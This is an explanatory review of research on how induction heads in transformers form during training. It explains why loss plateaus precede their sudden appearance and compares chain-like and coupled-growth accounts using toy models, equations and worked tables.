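# How the parts of an induction head interact and make hidden progress before it suddenly appears

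## The induction circuit and its sudden appearance in training

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, that continues repeated patterns. When the current token (a word or a piece of one) has occurred earlier in the text, the head attends to the token that followed it last time and makes that token more likely to be predicted next. For example, if a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace", the head raises the probability of "Lovelace" after the next "Ada". In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found these heads in small transformers with two attention layers but never in those with one. The heads worked even on repeated strings of random tokens, where memorised facts about which words go together could not help.

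Induction heads tend to appear abruptly during training. In small models trained on a single task, the loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces) hardly falls during a long plateau. Then, within a comparatively short time, the loss drops and a working induction head appears. Many papers call this transition a phase change. Researchers disagree about what happens inside the network during the plateau. The head's parts may be developing with little effect on the loss, they may be slowing each other's development, or the network may have settled into a different solution that it later abandons.

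### Attention heads and the residual stream

A transformer processes text as a sequence of positions, one per token. Each position has a vector, a list of numbers, that starts as an encoding of its token, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage and colleagues call this vector the residual stream. It does no computing itself, but layers read from it and write to it, and whatever a layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them deletes it. Induction depends on the vector having enough dimensions to store a record of another token alongside the position's own.

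Attention heads move information between positions. At each position *t* a head computes three vectors from the residual stream *h*: a query, a key and a value. In a notation close to that of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, these are

*q*ₜ = *W*_Q *h*ₜ,  *k*ₜ = *W*_K *h*ₜ,  *v*ₜ = *W*_V *h*ₜ,

where the *W*s are matrices of weights that training adjusts. The head compares the query at position *t* with the key at every position *s* up to and including *t*:

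attention from *t* to *s* = softmax(*q*ₜ · *k*ₛ / √*d*),

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then averages the value vectors with those weights, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, *W*_O, and adds it to the residual stream at *t*.

Queries and keys determine where a head takes information from, while values and the output matrix determine what it passes on. These depend on different weights, so a head can attend to the right place but pass on something useless, or copy tokens faithfully from the wrong place. It therefore makes sense to track the progress of matching and copying separately during training.

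### Why one layer is not enough

When a text contains A, then B, and later A again, an induction head at the second A has to attend to B because the token before B was A. But in the first layer, the key at B depends only on B (and perhaps on its position), so the score between the second A and B can't reflect what came before B. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) say in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that B and the second A start out with no information in common.

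Elhage and colleagues found that the heads of a one-layer model can still implement cruder rules, which they call skip-trigrams. These have the form "if *keep* appeared earlier and the current token is *in*, make *mind* more likely". Many of these rules copy an earlier token to a place where general statistics suggest it could plausibly come next, but they cannot use information about how the token was just used in this particular text.

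A second layer solves the problem if a head in the first layer attends to the preceding token and writes that token's content into the current position. The residual stream at B then contains information about A, the token before it, and a second-layer head can include that information in its key for B. The first-layer head is the previous-token head, and the second-layer head is the induction head. Together they form the induction circuit.

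Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested this reasoning in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* by changing the architecture. They gave every head a trainable weight that mixes the key at each position with the key at the position before it. This supplies the information that a previous-token head would otherwise have to provide. With this change, one-layer models became much better at using their context, which they had not done before, and models with two or more layers improved earlier in training. One-layer models seem to have lacked access to the preceding token.

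### The circuit at work on "A 0 B 1 A"

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) uses the example sequence A 0 B 1 A. The letters are items, the digits are their labels, and the network has to supply the label for the last item, which is 0. After an ideal previous-token head has run, the positions hold the following.

| Position | Own token | Token stored by the previous-token head |
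|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | 0 | A |
| 3 | B | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | B |
| 5 | A | 1 |

In the second layer, the query at position 5 encodes A. Only position 2 has A in its stored column, so the head attends there. The token at position 2 is 0, which the head copies to the output.

Singh and colleagues break this into five computations, and it helps to see what goes wrong when one of them fails.

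1. Attend to the previous token. The first-layer head at position 2 puts its weight on position 1. If it spread its attention evenly over everything so far, position 4 would end up with a blend that also contains the first A, and the final A would partly match both labels.
2. Copy that token forward. The head writes A into the residual stream at position 2. Perfect attention achieves nothing if what it writes is unusable.
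3. Read from the right parts of the residual stream. The induction head must take its query from the final token itself, its keys from what the previous-token head stored, and its values from the labels. If it took its keys from the tokens' own content, the final A would match the A at position 1 and miss the label.
4. Match. The score has to be high when query and key encode the same token and low otherwise, whichever token it is.
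5. Copy to the output. The head turns the label it has attended to into a prediction.

The first two belong to the previous-token head and the other three to the induction head. Trained networks are messier than this scheme. Singh and colleagues found that three previous-token heads in their network fed several induction heads, with no one-to-one pairing. They also found that some of the other first-layer heads helped with the copying.

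Muşat and colleagues studied a simplified two-layer model and proved that training from all-zero weights on suitably symmetric data can change only 19 numbers, however large the model. In their experiments, just three of the 19 grew large: one for attending from each label to the item before it, one for matching, and one for copying the label out. When they held the other 16 at zero, the circuit emerged much as before, though slightly sooner. In that setting, at least, this coarser division into three parts is enough to reproduce the whole loss curve.

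### The original observation

Olsson and colleagues brought the sudden appearance of induction heads to wide attention by analysing 34 transformers over the course of training. They measured how much a longer context improves a model's predictions by subtracting its loss at the 500th token of a text from its loss at the 50th. Early in training the gap was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). It rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed there for the rest of training, at almost every model size. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability, on a geometric average, at the 500th token as at the 50th.

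In the same window, heads that behave as induction heads on random repeated sequences formed abruptly. The loss curve also showed a visible bump, the only place where its descent did not steadily flatten out. For the large models, the window lay perhaps 1–2% of the way through training. One-layer models showed none of this. Olsson and colleagues checked that the window did not coincide with any scheduled change in the learning rate or similar settings, and some small models trained on a different dataset behaved the same way. All the other models, however, were trained on the same tokens in the same order, so a common cause in the data remains possible.

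They also argued that induction heads account for most in-context learning (a model's ability to use its context to predict better) in transformers of any size, though they acknowledge that the support is uneven. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models destroyed nearly all of the measured in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) gives a reason for caution. Under ordinary training, 12 of a model's 128 heads scored above 80% on a test of induction-style attention, while only one did under an altered training regime called HAPAX. More abstract in-context learning could still emerge under HAPAX without the abrupt transition, so the suddenness seems to belong to the copying circuit and not to in-context learning in general.

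The narrower observation has held up well. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds that even smaller models learn to repeat a sequence early and abruptly, and that larger ones learn to do so faster from the same data. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) scores every head in a small model on how closely it resembles a previous-token head or an induction head. At step 120, before the loss drops, all the scores are negligible. By step 200, the first-layer heads attend to the previous token and the second-layer heads to the token after the match. Two snapshots 80 steps apart can't show whether one kind of head formed slightly before the other, and the weights may already have changed considerably while the attention scores were still negligible.

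### A version small enough to take apart

Most of the more detailed work uses small models. Singh and colleagues, for example, trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer with eight heads in each layer on sequences of the form A 0 B 1 A. The items were images of handwritten characters from the standard Omniglot dataset, and the labels came from a set of five. The pairing of characters and labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so memorising it did not help and the model had to get the answer from the context. A full training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, which makes the experiment easy to repeat with one thing changed.

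The loss on each sequence is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Spreading the probability evenly over all five labels would give a loss of log 5, about 1.61, and an accuracy of 20%. The network soon improved on this, then plateaued at a loss of log 2, about 0.69, and an accuracy of 50%. During the plateau it put roughly equal probability on the two labels present in the sequence and almost none on the other three. The loss then fell suddenly to near zero, and accuracy reached 99.99%. As the loss fell, the second-layer heads came to attend more to the correct label than to the incorrect one. The trained network also worked on characters and pairs of labels that Singh and colleagues had held out of training, so it had not simply memorised its training sequences.

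During the log 2 plateau, the network has already learned to carry both labels from the context to the output, but not to choose between them. When Singh and colleagues cut the direct connection from the first-layer heads to the output, the loss got worse at checkpoints before the transition and barely changed at the end of training. So the first-layer heads contribute directly to the prediction early in training, perhaps through skip-trigrams, but hardly do so by the end.

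### Why does training build either head?

Gradient descent, the procedure that trains these networks, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. It does not favor a change that would lower the loss only in combination with another change not yet made. The two heads seem to depend on each other in this way. Recording the previous token more accurately does not lower the loss if no later head reads the record, and a head that compares the current token with such records finds nothing if there are none. Singh and colleagues state the common presumption that neither head is useful on its own for reducing the loss. Taken strictly, this implies that training should build neither head, yet the circuit forms. The researchers reproduced their main findings from five different random starting points.

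The plateau may arise partly because the network is near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Singh and colleagues suggest this for their own task. A network that starts close to a saddle point, but not exactly on it, has a very small gradient and can slowly move away.

The parts are also not quite useless on their own. Muşat and colleagues point out that attention that has learned nothing still returns an average of everything in the context. That average contains the right label, so copying it to the output gives a lower loss than predicting zero, even before any matching works. An untrained first layer also leaves a faint trace of each item at the label that follows it, because the item is among the things it averages. The parts therefore get some signal during the plateau, and the question is whether it is enough to build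 them while the loss barely moves.

### What "gradual" might mean

A good deal of confusion comes from the word "gradual", which can stand for three claims of very different strength.

In one sense, hidden progress just means that the weights change during the plateau. This is nearly always true and tells us little. Elhage and colleagues note that one can rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. The weights can therefore change a lot without the model getting any closer to forming an induction circuit.

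A stronger claim is that some component measurably improves during the plateau. Suppose a first-layer head puts 20% of its attention on the preceding token at one checkpoint and 60% at a later one, while the loss stays flat. That would be hidden progress in the proper sense, meaning a change that brings the model closer to the later solution without a matching fall in the loss. Researchers look for it with progress measures, which are quantities they compute at successive checkpoints of an ordinary training run. The choice of quantity matters because an attention score measures where a head attends, but not whether it copies anything useful from there.

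This improvement alone doesn't establish the strongest claim, that it determines when the transition happens. Suppose the previous-token head finished forming early, but matching took ten times as long for unrelated reasons. Speeding up the previous-token head would then barely change the timing of the transition, even if a progress measure showed the head improving clearly. Singh and colleagues call progress measures correlational for this reason. Establishing what sets the timing requires an intervention such as clamping, which means supplying a part in finished form from the start of training and seeing whether the transition moves.

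There are three competing explanations for the plateau in the loss before the induction head appears. In conjunctive completion, the parts form gradually and the loss drops when the last missing part is in place. In coupled growth, each part's learning speed depends on the state of the others, so they all learn slowly and then speed up together. In reorganization, the drop happens when the model replaces or restructures an earlier way of solving the task, such as splitting its prediction evenly between the two labels in the context.

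## The view that the parts form one after another and the last one completes the circuit

A simple model of conjunctive completion is that an induction circuit's usefulness is roughly the product of how well its three parts work. A circuit with every part half finished then gives only an eighth of its eventual benefit, and a circuit missing one part gives none. The parts could therefore develop a lot during a plateau, and the loss would drop when the last one arrived, without anything unusual happening inside the network at that moment.

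### Where the idea of hidden progress comes from

The idea that a flat training curve can conceal steady learning owes much to work on a puzzle called sparse parity. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, gave networks strings of random +1s and −1s. The correct answer was the product of a few of these numbers, and the network had to discover which ones. A guess that includes only some of the right positions correlates with the answer no better than a random guess, so the error stays near 50% for a long time and then falls quickly. In a million runs, none succeeded near the start, though some should have if the networks were searching blindly until they got lucky. The largest change in any single weight also grew gradually while the error stayed flat. Barak and colleagues called such a quantity a progress measure if it also predicted the time left until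 success.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, derived such measures from a finished circuit. They trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. It soon memorised its training examples but failed on new ones until around step 10,000, when its accuracy on those rose sharply, a pattern known as grokking. They found that the final network adds by combining waves of five frequencies, and then removed those frequencies from the output of earlier checkpoints. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, removing them harmed the network's predictions more and more while the ordinary losses stayed flat, so the circuit was forming well before the jump in accuracy.

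That result is better evidence for hidden progress than for conjunctive completion. Nanda and colleagues found that the jump came while the network was losing its memorised answers, after the general circuit had formed. They also could not predict when the jump would come. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers typically derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

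### Reddy's task and what the measurements found

*The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (Reddy, 2024) applied this approach to induction heads and gave the most developed model of parts forming in sequence. The task is similar to A 0 B 1 A but larger. Each sequence contains eight items, each followed by its label, and then a target item whose label the network must choose from 32 possibilities. The items are noisy vectors that fall into classes, and at least one item in the context belongs to the target's class.

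A network could solve this task by memorising the label of every class. To encourage it to use the context, Reddy mixed in sequences with new classes and random labels. These sequences made up 80% of training in the run Reddy examines most closely. The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier that turns their output into a label.

Accuracy on new classes first crept up and then jumped to 100%. Reddy suspected that the slow phase consisted of learning to guess among the labels present in the context, which raises accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. To check, Reddy tracked four quantities in six training runs:

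| Quantity | When it rose |
|---|---|
| Probability of predicting some label from the context | Slow phase |
| Target's total attention to the labels, right or wrong | Slow phase |
| First-layer attention to the preceding token | At the transition |
| Target's attention to the correct label | At the transition |

The suspicion was right, but the table shows no partly formed previous-token head during the plateau. Before the transition, the first-layer head spread its attention evenly. During the slow phase, the network got better at moving labels from the context to the output, which is part of copying.

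To test whether either of the early changes was necessary for the later ones, Reddy built a reduced network in which three adjustable numbers replace the attention layers. The first controls attention to the preceding token, the second controls matching, and the third controls a general preference for labels over items. The reduced network went through the same stages, with a shorter slow phase. When Reddy fixed the preference for labels at zero, the transition looked the same, so that preference is not necessary for the transition, even though it rose beforehand in the full network.

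Learning to guess among the context's labels mattered more. Reddy removed the advantage of doing this by using only eight labels in total and putting all eight in every sequence, so that limiting the guess to labels in the context ruled none out. Only two of six runs then reached the induction solution, while the other four moved slowly to a worse one. The full network likewise learned reliably only when there were more possible labels than labels in the context.

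### The induction head as three nested functions

To explain these results, Reddy wrote the loss as a function of three numbers. Below, *N* is the number of item–label pairs in the context and *L* is the number of possible labels. The equations are easiest to read from the first layer outwards, with two intermediate quantities, *a* and *p*, written separately.

*a* = exp(β) / (exp(β) + *N*)

*y* = α*a*

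*p* = exp(*y*) / (exp(*y*) + 2*N*)

*z*′ = ξ*p*

*z* = ξ(exp(*y*) − 1) / (exp(*y*) + 2*N*)

loss = log[1 + (*N* − 1) exp(−*z*) + (*L* − *N*) exp(−*z*′)]

The number β is the strength of the previous-token head, and *a* is the share of attention that a label gives to the item before it. The *N* in the denominator of *a* is the number of tokens that compete for this attention. This number depends on the label's position, so Reddy uses a typical value.

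The number α is the strength of matching. It multiplies *a* because the target can only match what the previous-token head has stored. Their product *y* is the correct label's advantage in the second layer's attention scores, and *p* is the share of attention the correct label receives.

The last number, ξ, measures copying. It is large when the classifier, given a label's vector, scores that label much higher than any other. Multiplying by ξ turns attention into a lead at the output. The correct label's lead is *z* over the wrong labels in the context and *z*′ over labels that do not appear there. The loss is low when both leads are large.

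When training starts with all three numbers at zero, using Reddy's *N* = 8 and *L* = 32, every label gets the same probability and the loss is log 32, about 3.47. The gradients for α and β are exactly zero, because where the heads attend doesn't affect the output when ξ is zero. The gradient for ξ is −(*L* − *N*)/(*L*(2*N* + 1)), or about −0.044, so only copying starts to improve.

As in the model of Muşat and colleagues, copying helps even before attention has learned anything. Here each token gets 1/17 of the attention, so the classifier receives a weak signal from the labels in the context and none from absent labels. As ξ grows, the network rules out the 24 absent labels and the loss falls towards log 8, about 2.08. It can't fall further, since all eight labels in the context still get equal attention and *z* stays at zero. Reddy identifies this stage with the slow phase.

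Once ξ is positive, moving attention to the correct label affects the output, and the gradient for α contains ξ as a factor. This gradient also contains *a*, which is 1/9 when β is zero, so matching begins by using the faint record that an untrained first layer leaves. The gradient for β contains both ξ and α, so the previous-token head cannot start forming until copying and matching have begun. In Reddy's simulations, the slow rise of ξ ends in a rapid rise of α and β.

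Nesting makes the fall in the loss steeper still. The previous-token strength passes through one exponential function, the result passes through another in the second layer, and the classifier applies a third. Suppose that copying is already fairly good, with ξ held at 20, and that α and β rise together in equal steps. The equations then give these values:

| α and β | Attention to preceding token | Attention to correct label | Loss |
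|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 6% | 2.73 |
| 1 | 25% | 7% | 2.44 |
| 2 | 48% | 14% | 1.30 |
| 3 | 72% | 35% | 0.04 |
| 4 | 87% | 67% | 0.00 |

The first step lowers the loss by 0.3 and the next two lower it by a total of 2.4, leaving almost no loss for the last step to remove. Going from 11% to 25% in the first layer hardly changes attention in the second, because a small advantage in score has little effect when there are 16 other tokens. In real training the steps would also be unequal, because gradient descent moves a parameter faster where the slope is steeper, so the network would cross the middle of the table quickly. Reddy describes the loss landscape as having a cliff.

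The three-number model leaves out the randomness of training and the limited size of the vectors. Still, a version of the reduced network with only α, β and the classifier also reproduced how the data affects whether the full network memorises or uses the context, which is a harder test than matching one loss curve. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) finds a similar order on a different task. Its probes, which measure how many of the desired associations each weight matrix has stored, show that the output matrix learns first. The associations stored there then allow the key and query matrices to learn where to attend.

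### Is a chain already an interaction?

Reddy's model may not be an example of conjunctive completion. In the simplest version of that view, the parts develop independently, each at its own speed, and the slowest one determines when the loss drops. In Reddy's equations, however, matching cannot start until copying has made some progress. Because one part depends on the other, a defender of coupled growth could reasonably count the model as an example of that view instead.

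At the start, though, copying has its own gradient and would keep improving even if α and β stayed at zero. The dependence runs one way, from copying to matching to the previous-token head, so "chain" fits. Once matching begins to improve, the gradient for ξ gains a term that grows with exp(*y*) − 1, so better matching makes further improvements in copying more valuable while wrong labels in the context still compete. The parts therefore speed each other up during the drop. On this reading, a chain causes most of the wait in Reddy's model, and the interaction between the parts causes most of the suddenness.

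The same equations describe either a chain or a mutual dependence, depending on how many labels the task has. If *L* equals *N*, the term for absent labels disappears, and near the starting point the loss is approximately log *N* minus a constant times ξα. The gradients for copying and matching are then each proportional to the other part, so neither can begin to form alone. The starting point is now a saddle point, with one path leading to the induction solution and another to the worse solution that four of Reddy's six runs reached.

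Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, found the same thing in a simpler setting. Each of their context tokens already combines an item with its label, so the task needs no previous-token head and one layer is enough. Their approximate equations for early training follow just two numbers, with β now standing for the strength of matching and *w* for copying:

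d*w*/d*t* = (*c*₁/*N*)(exp(β) − *c*₂*w*)

dβ/d*t* = (*c*₁/*N*) *w* exp(β)

The quantities *c*₁ and *c*₂ depend on how much the rest of the network has memorised, and *c*₁ shrinks as memorisation removes the remaining error. When both β and *w* are zero, training initially pushes only copying to grow. Growth in copying then makes matching grow, which speeds up copying in return. The initial push arises because a context may happen to contain more of one of the two possible labels, and the target is then slightly more likely to have that label. If the two labels always occur equally often, the push vanishes, the origin becomes a saddle point, and the network may never learn the in-context solution.

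Hidden progress can't show which account is right, since both allow it. Research on hidden progress involved interaction from the start. Barak and colleagues proved their clearest result about plateaus for a simplified network that multiplies several factors together. The gradient for each factor is the product of all the others, so how fast each factor changes depends on the rest. The network spends nearly all of its training time at an error of 49% or more.

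The same caution applies to evidence about training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces which training samples contributed most to the formation of induction heads and finds them spread evenly over training, even though the heads' scores jump. Its experiments replaced the influential samples in the 100 steps around the jump with influential samples from earlier or later. These replacements always worked better than random samples, and the heads kept developing even when 95% of the samples in that window were masked. The paper calls this steady accumulation. It is good evidence against the idea that a few special texts trigger the transition. But a network slowly leaving a saddle point would also be shaped by data from the whole run, so the even spread doesn't show that the parts grew independently.

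### The objection that tracking shows only correlation

Singh and colleagues, citing Reddy's work, object that progress measures are only correlational. The objection holds even if a measure involves switching something off at each checkpoint, because this shows what a component contributes to the output at that moment, but not how its earlier growth affected the way other components learned. Singh and colleagues also give an example in which progress measures don't distinguish a part that learns smoothly by itself from a group of interacting parts.

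The objection applies fully to the four quantities Reddy tracked, but less to the rest of the work, because Reddy also intervened on training. For example, the target's general attention to labels rose in the slow phase and seemed to be a step toward the induction head, but fixing it at zero in the reduced network left the transition unchanged. Tracking alone would have been misleading here, as Singh and colleagues warn, and Reddy's own experiment revealed the mistake.

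The evidence that the slow early phase helps is limited, because Reddy removed it by changing the task, which also changed the data and the possible shortcuts. Two of six runs succeeded without the phase. The results therefore support the conclusion that it makes the induction solution much easier to reach, but not that the solution requires it. Reddy did not test how much of the wait would disappear if the network had a finished copying mechanism from the start.

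Progress measures are still useful. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that theirs correctly identified copying as quicker to learn than a larger group of steps that includes matching. The measures also need only saved checkpoints, so they can be used on large language models whose developers keep the training data private. They are probably best used to suggest which part might be delaying the transition, so that researchers can intervene on it.

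### What the view predicts

If the parts form before the circuit works, some measure of them should rise while the loss is still flat. The plain version of conjunctive completion predicts this for every part except the last. Reddy's chain predicts it only for copying, because matching and the previous-token head get very little gradient until copying is well under way. A previous-token head that stays near chance until the loss drops would be evidence against independent parts but not against a chain.

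If this view is right, the parts should also form in the same order in every run. In Reddy's equations, copying forms first, then matching, then the previous-token head. The measurements confirm only that copying comes first, because attention to the preceding token and attention to the correct label appeared together at the transition. Muşat and colleagues' proof about the order in their own simplified model provides a separate check.

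The most useful prediction is that if the parts are independent and one finishes long after the others, clamping that part, which means supplying it from the start, should remove most of the wait.

In Reddy's chain, the long wait is for copying to form, so copying is the part to supply to shorten it. Reddy suggests that weight tying, a common technique in which a model uses the same vectors to encode tokens and to score its predictions, might do this by aligning the classifier with the labels from the start. Supplying a perfect previous-token head would instead help with matching, because it would raise *a* from 1/9 to nearly 1 and make the initial slope for matching about nine times as steep, but it would not change the initial gradient for copying.

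## The view that the parts grow together because each depends on the others

In Reddy's model, copying can start to form by itself and the other parts follow, whereas in purely coupled growth no part can start to form by itself. Each part might be quick to learn if the others already worked, but none of them work at the beginning of training.

### Tasks with several things to get right at once

Singh and colleagues build on a toy model that Jermyn and Shlegeris (2022) used to explain why loss curves are often S-shaped, with a flat stretch, a steep drop and another flat stretch. Jermyn and Shlegeris propose that some tasks need several components to be right at the same time. In one of their examples, an attention head has good queries and keys but a random output matrix, so the head is of little use and the gradient on the queries and keys is weak. As the output matrix improves, that gradient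 gets stronger and the queries and keys improve, which in turn strengthens the gradient on the output matrix.

A task with only one component behaves differently. Suppose training must bring a single number *a* to 1, and the loss is ½(1 − *a*)². The gradient is proportional to the remaining error, so *a* moves fastest at the start and the loss curve has no plateau.

In their simplest two-component task, Jermyn and Shlegeris trained two vectors whose products had to match a target table. A random vector with many entries is almost perpendicular to the correct one, so it contains only a trace of the right answer. At first the wrong part of each vector shrinks, which lowers the loss somewhat. The loss then stays flat while the correct part grows, and drops again once that part is large. But the plateau disappeared when the target was so complex that 100 pairs of 100-number vectors had to reproduce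 it together, because random vectors then overlap with the target from the start.

### The three-vector model

Singh and colleagues use three vectors, *a*, *b* and *c*, to stand for three interacting parts of a circuit. With primes marking the correct values, the loss is

loss = ½ Σᵢⱼₖ (*a*′ᵢ *b*′ⱼ *c*′ₖ − *a*ᵢ *b*ⱼ *c*ₖ)²

The sum runs over every way of choosing one entry from each vector, so the loss depends on the vectors only through their products. Gradient descent changes *a* as follows, and the equations for *b* and *c* have the same form:

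d*a*/d*t* = (*b*·*b*′)(*c*·*c*′) *a*′ − |*b*|²|*c*|² *a*

The term with *a*′ moves *a* towards its correct value. Its strength depends on *b*·*b*′ and *c*·*c*′, which measure how much of their own correct values *b* and *c* already contain. If either contains none, *a* does not move towards its correct value, however far away it is. The term with the minus sign shrinks whatever is already in *a*.

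When all three vectors are zero, both terms are zero and the vectors don't change. Singh and colleagues prove that this is a saddle point. To see why, suppose the vectors are replaced by three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, whose correct values are all 1. The loss is then ½(1 − *abc*)², which equals ½ when all three are zero. Changing all three to a small positive value ε makes the product ε³ and lowers the loss by about ε³. Changing one to −ε and the other two to ε raises the loss by about the same amount.

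With only two numbers, the loss changes by about ε². If ε is 0.01, the loss falls by about 0.0001 with two numbers and by 0.000001 with three. The surface for two numbers curves downwards at zero in the direction where both grow, but with three, every second derivative there is zero as well, so the surface around the saddle is much flatter and training takes longer to leave it.

### How long three numbers take

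Each of the three numbers changes at a rate equal to the product of the other two, times the remaining error:

d*a*/d*t* = *bc*(1 − *abc*)

If they start equal they stay equal, and a single number *x* describes all of them:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*²(1 − *x*³)

Solving this from *x* = 0.1 gives the values below. One unit of time is how long a single number, learned alone, takes to close 63% of the gap to its target.

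| *x* | Product *x*³ | Time | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.499 |
| 0.2 | 0.008 | 5.0 | 0.492 |
| 0.3 | 0.027 | 6.7 | 0.473 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 8.1 | 0.383 |
| 0.7 | 0.343 | 8.9 | 0.216 |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 9.5 | 0.037 |

*x* takes 9.5 time units to grow from 0.1 to 0.9. In the first 6.7 units, *x* triples, but the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.47. While *x* is small, it closely follows *x*₀/(1 − *x*₀*t*), where *x*₀ is the starting value. Doubling from 0.1 to 0.2 takes 5 units, and doubling again takes about half as long. The drop in loss looks sudden, but it follows from the same equation throughout, without a special trigger.

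The loss is flat at first both because it depends on a product and because the numbers slow each other's growth. Suppose the loss still depended on their product, but each number grew independently, as fast as a single number learned alone. They would all get from 0.1 to 0.9 in 2.2 units of time, and the stretch from 0.1 to 0.3 would take 0.25 units, or 11% of that time. With coupling, that stretch takes 70% of the time. Coupled growth can therefore produce a long plateau even when every part is easy to learn, while conjunctive completion can explain one only if at least one part is slow for reasons of its own.

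The wait also depends heavily on how many numbers there are and how small they are at the start. These are the times to reach 0.9 when all of them start equal:

| Numbers multiplied | Starting at 0.1 | Starting at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 99.5 |
| 4 | 49.9 | 5,000 |

Some of the difference arises because three numbers at 0.1 have a smaller product, 0.001, than two numbers at 0.1. But two numbers whose product starts at 0.001 still need only 4.2 units.

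Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived the two-number case long before the work on induction heads, in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, from networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. They found that the product follows an S-shaped curve and that *a*² − *b*² never changes during training. In the three-number model, the difference between any two squares is also constant, because every square grows at the same rate, 2*abc*(1 − *abc*). If the numbers start close together, none can get far ahead of the rest.

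The starting signs also matter. If one number starts at −0.05 and the others at 0.1, the product has the wrong sign. All three then move towards zero, and they start to grow only after the negative one crosses it. Two runs that start with weights of similar size can therefore have plateaus of different lengths.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that the pattern in the second table also holds for a class of fully connected networks. They start the first *r* layers at a small scale ε and the rest at ordinary size. The time to leave the saddle hardly depends on ε when *r* is 1, grows like log(1/ε) when *r* is 2, and grows like 1/ε^(*r* − 2) when *r* is 3 or more. Adding layers of ordinary size does not change these rates. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) had already found a similar difference between linear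 networks with two layers and those with more. If something like this holds for attention, the length of the plateau depends more on how many parts of the induction circuit start out weak than on how many parts it has.

### Smooth alone, sudden in company

A part that is quick and smooth to learn by itself did not necessarily develop smoothly during the plateau. With *b* and *c* held at 1, the equation for *a* is d*a*/d*t* = 1 − *a*, so *a* starts at 0.1 with a speed of 0.9. In ordinary training, where *b* and *c* also start at 0.1, *a* has the same target but starts with a speed of 0.01 and goes through a plateau and a jump.

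Singh and colleagues demonstrated this with their three vectors. During ordinary training, they tracked how closely the direction of *a* matched the correct one. They also computed the loss at each checkpoint with *b* and *c* replaced by their correct values. Both measures changed abruptly. When they instead kept *b* and *c* correct throughout training, the loss fell along a smooth exponential curve.

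Progress measures can still detect change during the plateau. In the three-number example, the loss that *a* would give with perfect partners, ½(1 − *a*)², falls from 0.405 to 0.245 over the same 6.7 units in which the actual loss barely moves. How hidden progress unfolds is therefore more informative than whether it occurs. Under coupled growth the parts should speed up together, so a part that rose steadily and finished long before the others would be hard to explain.

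### The same equation in an attention layer

In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) found this equation in an attention layer simple enough to analyse. Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the attention scores directly as weights. Each sequence in their task contains input-output pairs related by a linear rule that changes from sequence to sequence, and the model has to predict the output for a new input.

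One version of the layer merges each head's query and key matrices into a single matrix. Each head's prediction then depends on the product of two trained quantities, the merged matrix and a value weight. When both start small, they stay near zero for a time that grows with the logarithm of one over their starting size, and then the loss drops once.

Real transformers keep queries and keys separate. With one query vector *q* and one key vector *k* per head, the prediction depends on a product of three quantities, *v*, *k* and *q*. Zhang and colleagues found that during each plateau and the drop after it, the three have about the same size in the head that is learning, and the value weight approximately obeys

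τ d*v*/d*t* = λ²*v*² − λ³κ*v*⁵

Here λ is how much the inputs vary in the direction the head is learning, τ sets the unit of time, and κ is a correction that approaches 1 for long contexts. Setting all three to 1 gives d*v*/d*t* = *v*² − *v*⁵, which is the three-number equation.

In the separate version, the loss dropped several times instead of once. A head with a single key and query can learn only one direction, so when the inputs varied in four directions, the loss fell four times, with a plateau before each drop. The network learned the direction with the most variation first, and the later plateaus were longer. Given enough heads, the merged and separate versions can compute the same functions, and in this task they end at the same solution. The number of drops therefore depends on how the weights are divided up as well as on the task.

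A variation on this experiment provides direct evidence of coupling in ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues gave each head several key-query pairs that shared one value weight. The first pair in a head had to grow from almost nothing along with the value weight. Later pairs started with a value weight that had already grown, so they received larger gradients and formed faster. With eight directions to learn and four pairs per head, only two plateaus stood out, compared with eight when each head had one pair.

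The model has one layer, and each input already shares a token with its output, so it needs no previous-token head and has no induction circuit. The coupling is between the weights of a single head, so these results don't show whether two heads in different layers depend on each other in the same way. Simulations with softmax attention also showed the same contrast between one drop and several, with phases of much slower training between the drops.

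### Where the toy model may fail to describe attention

The product model cannot move from exactly zero, but softmax attention sometimes can, as the early growth of copying in Reddy's model illustrates. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) proves for a simplified task that attention learns even when all its weights start at zero. The weights that set where the head attends grow at a different rate from those that set what it passes on, though each affects the other. In these settings, zero may not be a saddle point.

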